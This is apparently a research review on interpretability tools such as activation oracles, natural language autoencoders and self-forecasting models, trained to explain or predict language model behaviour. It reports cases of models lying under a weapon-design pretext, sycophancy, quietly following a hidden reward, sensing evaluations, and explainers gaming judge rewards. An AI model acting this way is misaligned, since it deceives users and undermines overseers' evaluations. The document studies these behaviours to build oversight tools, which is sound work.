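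*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) turns such experiments into a reward. The model in training sees a conversation and a proposed edit, and states the probability $p$ that a certain behaviour will occur after the edit. If $y$ is the measured rate, the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$. The squared error is known as the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. Write $q$ for the average value of $y$. The expected reward is then

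$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\left[1-(p-y)^2\right] &= 1-p^2+2pq-\mathbb{E}[y^2]\\ &= 1-(p-q)^2-\mathrm{Var}(y)\end{aligned}$$

The variance does not depend on $p$, so the reward is highest when $p = q$. Some reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. If a behaviour occurs 70% of the time and the reward is $1-|p-y|$ for a single outcome, predicting 100% gets 0.70 on average, while predicting the true rate of 70% gets 0.58. With the Brier reward, predicting 70% gets 0.79 on average and predicting 100% gets 0.70.

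In one training question, the user asks for a reply in the right language to the message "has,lo,que,quieras". The assistant treated this message as a greeting in 3 of 10 responses, and in 2 of 10 after a paragraph about using a search engine was deleted. The researchers smooth each rate slightly towards one half, so the target for the rate after the deletion is 2.5/11, or about 0.23. A forecast of 20% scores 0.999 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.67.

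LLM judges still label the behaviour. One model chooses the behaviour and defines it with a yes-or-no question, and another answers that question for each response. But the labelling model can see the evidence in the response, such as whether it treats a message as a greeting. If the labelling model makes systematic mistakes, the forecaster will learn to predict them, but training won't reward a plausible story about a hidden state.

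### An observer inside the model

This project uses the target model itself, Qwen3.6-27B, as the forecaster instead of an activation oracle. The model has an added role, called the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer processes the conversation with the same weights as the assistant, so it can use the same internal computation.

Training began with supervised learning on about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer saw only the user's prompt and predicted something about the assistant's reply. In the other half, the assistant had replied under an instruction hidden from the observer, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer answered questions about the reply. Reinforcement learning followed, with 4,520 questions about edited prompts and a set of multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply. The wrong options were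 other models' replies to the same prompt, so knowing how chatbots usually respond was not enough to pick the right one. Throughout, the researchers trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

The test covered five kinds of misbehaviour that the observer had not trained on. For example, when asked a chemistry question about solvents, the assistant chose the same answer in 12 of 15 samples. When the user claimed to be designing a weapon, it gave a different answer in 4 of 5. The observer had to recognise this different answer as a lie. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random case of misbehaviour above a random innocent one (0.5 is chance).

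| Method, without written reasoning | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A larger outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

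The observer's 0.907 comes from the supervised stage, so it is not evidence for the Brier reward. Reinforcement learning, which was meant to help the observer reason before answering, raised its mean AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, about level with the larger outside model's 0.822. The researchers suspect that scores with reasoning are lower mainly because the observer has to state one rounded percentage, whereas scores without reasoning use the exact probabilities it assigns to each answer. The reinforcement learning stage mixed two kinds of question, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the Brier reward.

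The other models' poor results suggest that sharing weights with the assistant helps. But an activation oracle was better than the observer at predicting features of the assistant's next reply, with 71% of answers correct versus 63%. The oracle had been trained to predict behaviour, and the test came from the same project as the oracle.

Another reason for caution is that the test for reward hacking had only 40 items. Also, in 15.2% of the training examples with a hidden instruction, the answer quoted a different response from the one the observer saw, and the researchers did not remove these examples. They also say the observer may simply have learned to model the assistant's behaviour, as an outside forecaster would.

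In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three families of open models on questions about their own behaviour. The models improved overall, with some transfer to new tasks, but comparisons across models did not consistently show that the gains came from the models' access to their own internals.

Zeng and colleagues measure how much predictions improve on the best constant guess, because always predicting "no change" scores well when edits rarely change the model's behaviour. Even strong models make simple mistakes. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that its code would not start using loops if the prompt asked for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", but the share of its samples with loops rose from 40% to 100%.

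### From single answers to general rules

A forecast about one edit is easy to score but not very informative. Users would rather have a rule that covers many cases, and *Self-CTRL* rewards a model for stating rules that predict its own behaviour.

In its simplest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it for the biases. If the model's simulated flips of a coin contain $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, a stated bias $p$ earns

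$$k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = k/n$. Like the Brier reward, this formula favours the true rate. On coins left out of this training, the match between stated and simulated biases rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the correct biases of many more coins reached 0.62.

The second experiment was about refusals. The model described how it handles a category of requests, such as those involving hate speech, and a jury of LLM judges scored whether its actual responses matched the description. As a test, another model used the descriptions to write requests that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after.

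This reward can also cause collapse. When the researchers optimised it naively, models often reported that they follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which a judge can find consistent with almost any response. To discourage this, they asked for descriptions in a set format and gave the jurors conflicting ethical outlooks, so that they would disagree about a vague rule. The training prompts also had to include both requests the model would comply with and requests it would refuse, because Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one.

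*Self-CTRL* can also work in reverse and train the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules. This cut the success rate of attacks on a safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%. It may be a good way to make a model safer, but researchers who want to explain a model as it is have to keep its behaviour fixed. Otherwise, the explanations may become accurate because the model has changed to fit them.

Keeping a model's behaviour exactly fixed is difficult when the same model also produces the explanations, because training on explanations shifts the behaviour and the labels go out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the explanations can still match the new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing part of a prompt would change its answer, using labels from before training, and added a penalty that kept its behaviour close to the original. Where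 the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on three tasks. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

### Do explanations of activations help predict behaviour?

The models in these projects make predictions about themselves. An activation explainer could earn a similar reward if its explanations helped someone else predict the target model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether existing explanations help with such predictions. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

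No tool improved predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two target models or with predictors from any of three companies. The predictor did use the tools' outputs, but the helpful and misleading ones cancelled out. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but didn't link them. Among the claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output described the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

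Training on this kind of improvement would therefore have little to reinforce at first. Explainers would probably need supervised examples of causal statements before reinforcement learning could select the correct ones. Karvonen and colleagues have shown how to produce the experiments for these examples, at about $1 to $2 per investigation.

### Predicting the result of an intervention

Testing a causal claim about an activation requires intervening on it. In activation patching, researchers run the target model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, they might run it on "Paris is the capital of" and copy in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". Depending on the layer and the token, the output may switch from "France" to "Italy" or stay the same.

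Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict these outcomes. The explainer receives the sentence, the copied vector and the place where it goes, and has to say whether the output will change and what it will be. In a second task, it has to predict what happens when researchers remove a hint from a multiple-choice question. These are the shares of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were right on both points:

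| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues used supervised learning, but a program could use the same outcomes as a reward. They chose examples so that the output changed about half the time, which prevents an explainer from scoring well by always giving the same answer. An explainer can still do part of the task from general knowledge, such as supplying "Italy" when it recognises "Rome" in the copied vector. Guessing whether the change will take effect is harder because that depends on where the target model uses the information.

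A correct prediction here supports the narrow claim that this activation at this place affects this output. It does not test a longer description of what the activation means.

Guo and colleagues patched activations at many places in Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on its answer and on its explanation of that answer. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty on changing its behaviour. This suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on much of the same internal information, which good predictions alone could not have shown.

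### Steering with an edited explanation

A natural language autoencoder makes another kind of intervention possible, because its reconstructor turns text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit, so the model seemed to have chosen its rhyme already. The researchers then edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the activation $h$ at the line break:

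$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

At a high enough strength $\alpha$, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This experiment can detect explanations written in code, which reconstruction does not test for. The autoencoder described earlier writes "moon" for "tree", and its reconstructor undoes the swap. If a researcher changed "moon" to "tree" in an explanation, the reconstructor would turn the edit into a push from tree to moon. The target model would then move towards the moon instead of the tree, which would reveal the code.

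The rabbit experiment might have worked only because adding a vector for "mouse" makes a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this with a different edit. They told the model in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions' vectors. This increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did. Since the answers were only numbers, the edit cannot have worked by promoting the word "penalty".

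The researchers used these edits to check explanations after training. Basing the reward on them would take a lot of compute, because scoring each explanation would require new runs of the target model. Someone would also have to decide which edits to make and what effect each one should have.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Some claims do not predict any particular output. For example, Claude may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on the directional test mentioned earlier, which checks whether the share of transcripts with at least one explanation in 50 that refers to a test changes as expected. They ran it in three ways.

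The first comparison was between evaluations and ordinary use. The reading was 4% on coding sessions from inside Anthropic (2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations). It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected anything.

They also steered the model. To get a vector for being tested, they subtracted the model's activations on a neutral prompt from those on a prompt saying it was being tested. Adding this vector raised the reading on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the reading.

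Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The reading fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The first and last comparisons change the text, so an explainer that only recognised exam questions would pass them too. Success on the steering comparison is harder to explain this way because the prompt stays the same, although the steered model may write different responses. The steering vector might also represent the topic of testing without representing the belief that a test is taking place.

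Even if all three comparisons track the belief, they support only a relative measure. If the model's true credence is 80% in one setting and 40% in another, readings of 80% and 40% would pass a directional test, but so would 16% and 8%, or 99% and 95%. To calibrate the readings, researchers would need some cases where they knew the true credence.

The reading also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation mentions a test with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is $1-(1-s)^{50}$. This is 5% when $s$ is 0.1%, 39% when $s$ is 1% and 92% when $s$ is 5%. With ten tokens, an $s$ of 1% would give only 10%. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the reading was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often didn't include the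 relevant part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions.

### The right prediction for the wrong reason

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the cause. For example, two models could give the same answers about whether numbers are even, one by checking the last digit and the other by dividing by two and checking the remainder.

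| | Last-digit model | Remainder model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for 36 | Even | Even |
| Output for 47 | Odd | Odd |
| Output for 36 after researchers change the stored last digit to 7 | Odd | Even |

The explanation "it looks at the last digit" correctly predicts both models' answers for every whole number, so a Brier reward would give it the maximum score for both. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes the models, because they give the same answer however the prompt is edited.

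The same problem can arise with sycophancy. When a model adopts a user's wrong answer, it may now represent that answer as correct, or it may still represent its original answer as correct and give the user's answer to please them. Removing the user's opinion could restore the original answer in both cases, so this test may not distinguish between them. Someone investigating whether the model is dishonest needs to know which occurred.

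*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that when training rewards only a model's final answer, the answer need not depend on the written reasoning. The researchers measure this dependence by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how much the model's answers change. When they added this measure and a measure of the reasoning's verifiability to the reward, both improved without a loss of accuracy. An explainer's reward could likewise include the results of interventions as well as predictions.

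Interventions can also mislead. Suppose a third model calculates both the last digit and the remainder, and falls back on the remainder if the two disagree. Changing the stored digit would then leave its output the same, and a reward based on that experiment would penalize the correct explanation that the model normally relies on the last digit.

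## How can one tell whether a trained explainer reads the activations?

A rising reward is poor evidence that an explainer has got better at reading activations, because the reward also rises when the explainer learns to exploit the reward's errors.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran into a mild form of this problem when they trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with a judge that penalised false claims. Using the judge throughout training made false claims rarer, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer. For example, one source text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The autoencoder trained without the judge wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with it described an academic event in a "likely university setting". A score for accuracy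 alone would have made this look like a success, but Bazzani and Mossing also measured vagueness.

They then used the judge only for 50 extra steps at the end of training. Claims became substantially more accurate, and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. However, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied this reward and also graded the claims' accuracy, so some of the gain may come from the explainer learning what Opus accepts. The rubric also excluded claims about the model's inner state from scoring, because Opus could not check them.

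### How the first activation oracles failed

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models on practical questions. These oracles were trained on known answers, without a judge, so a new reward would have to fix their faults.

The researchers questioned an oracle at 77 points in the target model's reasoning about subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A judge classed 49.4% of the responses as generic. A typical generic response was that the model is uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem.

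More specific answers were often made up. When the target model was working out how to arrange plates, the oracle answered that the model was considering the letters of "BANANA". For each of four sums with results between −8,369 and 2,408, it answered that the model was about to produce the number 10.

Text inversion is harder to notice because the answers can be right. The researchers found 2,300 points where the target model changed course, then asked the oracle to explain each change. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

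In 15 cases, they also rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the model had a different reason to change course, but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of these cases, always by repeating a word that appeared just before those tokens. It must have got that word from the activations, but anyone with the transcript could have read the word in the text.

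An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, since it is a language model. The researchers asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about three topics censored in China. It detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without them. These samples are too small to show that the activations made the oracle less accurate, but they show that it didn't need them to answer correctly.

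### What AObench measures

Bauer and colleagues built their benchmark, AObench, around these complaints. Going by their descriptions, its eleven tasks need the following kinds of scoring:

| Task | What the oracle has to do | What can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Name the secret word | The known word |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the instructions shaping the target model | Known answers |
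| Number prediction | Name the numbers in an equation | The equation |
| Sycophancy | Recognise a sycophantic response | A known label |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the answer to a multiple-choice question if the model had to stop reasoning now | The model's answer |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning | What the model writes next |
| Missing information | Notice that a puzzle lacks a key fact | A known label, or a judge if the answer is open |
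| Activation Sensitivity | Answer differently when the same tokens follow a different context | A judge that compares the answers |
| Domain confusion | Get the subject of the problem right | A judge with the text |
| Hallucination | Avoid obvious inventions | A judge with the text |
| Vagueness | Make concrete, falsifiable statements | A judge |

Results on the last four tasks are harder to interpret after training on a judge's reward, because the team's reinforcement learning rubric rewarded almost the same qualities that these tasks measure. An oracle trained on that rubric could improve on them by learning what judges score highly. A gain on the first six tasks would be better evidence that the oracle reads the activations.

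The benchmark's overall hallucination score combines both kinds of task, averaging the hallucination and domain tasks with missing information and number prediction, so researchers should look at the four results separately. In their informal account, Bauer and colleagues also doubt that their vagueness score is very useful, because they did not trust Claude to judge vagueness. They recommend reading every new oracle's outputs by hand.

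### The text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is a language model that gets the text and the question but no activations. If it does as well as the explainer, the explainer's score is no evidence that the activations helped.

Li and colleagues applied this test to the six kinds of factual question on which text inversion had matched LIT, the explainer trained on LatentQA. Given only the original text, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64%, the same as LIT. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model scored 68% and LIT scored 61%. The scoring favoured LIT, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and models without LIT's training tend to be wordier.

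They also tested whether an explainer reports facts that the target model does not know. They taught an explainer about invented people and then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned about those people. LIT still gave the attributes it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so random guessing would explain the lowest figure but not the highest.

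Bauer and colleagues tried a stronger baseline early in their project. They trained a model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it all the text up to that point instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they say they are too uncertain about this result to offer it as strong evidence.

The result is plausible because the oracle is a copy of the target model, and another copy that reads the same text computes much the same activations. Bauer and colleagues argue that if the baseline matched the oracle on every task, oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring a model. Oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, and they could help audit a different model. For example, they could help audit a Taboo model, since an ordinary copy that reads the Taboo model's prompt has no access to the secret.

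A baseline's performance depends on how much text it gets. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a language model that saw only the tokens whose activations the oracle received explained none of 181 changes of course. When it also saw the user's prompt, it explained 51. Since an activation can carry information from all the earlier text, a fair baseline needs all of that text.

The choice of baseline model also matters. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. They removed documents that gave the answer away and tried 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate from an autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's own activations than from the document. This is some of the best evidence that an explainer can bring out information that a model has but cannot state. But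 Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input, so an auditor with access to Opus would not have needed the explanations.

A strong model may even be able to guess an explainer's best-known discoveries. In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had revealed the cause of a behaviour, including Claude's Russian replies to English prompts. When they described each behaviour to Opus without its cause, Opus could guess the cause in every case.

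Reconstruction scores need a text-only baseline too. Bazzani and Mossing built an autoencoder that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens and had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.8. On average, its explanations shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, so an explainer could get most of the score by copying the text.

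### Measurements that make an oracle look worse than it is

Bauer and colleagues found that a poor score can come from how researchers ask the question. On sycophancy, the original oracle defaulted to "No", which kept its accuracy at chance even though it ranked the responses well, with an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, not on the threshold between "Yes" and "No".

Suppose the oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% and 20% for two sycophantic responses, and 10% and 5% for two honest ones. It answers "No" to all four, so its accuracy is 50%. But it gives both sycophantic responses a higher probability than either honest one, so its AUC is 1. Changing the question from "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can shift accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable.

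The default to "No" may not explain all of the earlier failures on sycophancy. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reported an AUC, which was 0.60 at best, though on only 20 prompts. Even with a good AUC, the oracle's stated answer can be unreliable. Using the ranking requires the probabilities and some labelled cases to set a threshold.

Another common mistake is to give the oracle too few activations. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to change course and scored the answers out of 5:

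| Activations from the last | Mean score |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.26 |
| 5 tokens | 1.54 |
| 20 tokens | 1.94 |
| 50 tokens | 2.10 |

With activations from 20 tokens, the oracle roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. The researchers think the relevant information is spread over many tokens. But more activations also make the text easier to recover, which could explain part of the improvement.

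The best window width depends on the question. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of different widths before explaining them. As the window grew, the explanations revealed a Taboo word less often, because the word was mostly readable at a single position, the start of the assistant's turn. In another test, the target model had invented a fact that it could not look up. Explanations revealed the invention more often as the window grew, until it extended beyond the invented passage.

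### How much confidence does an answer deserve?

Bauer and colleagues' filter for Taboo answers keeps only those on which most samples agree. This makes the remaining answers much more reliable but discards many correct ones. Out of 100 items, the filter would keep about 19 answers, 18 of them correct, and discard about 28 other correct answers.

Samples can also share an error, as they do in a collapsed oracle or one that says "10" for every sum. Researchers can catch this by checking whether the agreed answer is also the usual answer for unrelated activations. They should also remeasure the link between agreement and accuracy after training on a judge's reward.

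Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence on Taboo models with 20 possible secret words. They used four oracles, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. Without activations, no method could have been right more than 5% of the time, because the oracle's input would have been the same for every word. The table shows how well each method's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones:

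| Source of the confidence score | AUC across the four oracles |
|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 listed words | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 samples at temperature 1 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for confidence | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |

Scoring the listed words was also the most accurate method, with 53% to 65% of answers correct, compared with 22% to 43% for a single free answer. An oracle that writes freely can choose generic words such as "secret" and "password" instead of the right one. When the free answer named none of the 20 listed words, scoring the list still found the right word in a third to a half of cases.

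The confidence score that the oracle wrote was useless. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time. An oracle for Qwen3.6-27B wrote 100% for both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", although agreement among samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

A list of candidates is rarely available when someone is looking for an unknown goal or belief. For free-form answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among samples. They needed only five secret words with known answers to choose a sampling temperature at which the agreement rate roughly matched the accuracy. Their results cover only secret words, and all four oracles had the same kind of training, so an oracle trained with reinforcement learning would need its own test.

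### Blind spots and abilities that fade

Even a highly confident oracle may not report everything it has picked up. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that, contrary to expectation, training an oracle on activations from a Taboo model made it worse at naming that model's word. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word exactly in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different word and 35% for those trained on a Taboo model with the same word.

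The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations. Removing the oracle's training updates from layers 18 to 23 also made the word more likely in its answers. On a target model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and a "moon" oracle did the reverse.

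The oracle probably learns to ignore a concept that is present in every training activation, because the concept doesn't help it tell one training answer from another. An auditor may well be looking for something constant, such as a goal that the target model always has, and training an oracle only on that model's activations could make this harder to find. The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and five words.

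An explainer's abilities can also decline while its reward keeps rising. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 autoencoders through 500 training steps. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Detection of secret words and injected concepts improved for most of training. A single test at the end would not have shown these differences.

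### A checklist for a new reward

1. Before training, audit the reward on planted facts that the explainer could plausibly get wrong, and measure how often it prefers a false explanation.
2. Give a text-only model all the text that the activations could draw on, the same questions and the same training. Set aside any test on which it matches the explainer.
3. Run the trained explainer without activations, then with activations from a different input. Its score should fall.
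4. Compare it with the explainer from before the new reward, first on held-out tasks with known answers. Use a different judge for open answers, and read some of them by hand.
5. For yes-or-no questions, report AUC as well as accuracy. For all questions, vary the wording and the number of activations.
6. Draw several samples per question, and check that agreement still predicts correct answers and that the agreed answer changes with the input.
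7. If the explainer misses something, train a probe to find out whether the information was there.
8. Repeat the tests at several points in training, and stop when they get worse, even if the reward is still rising.
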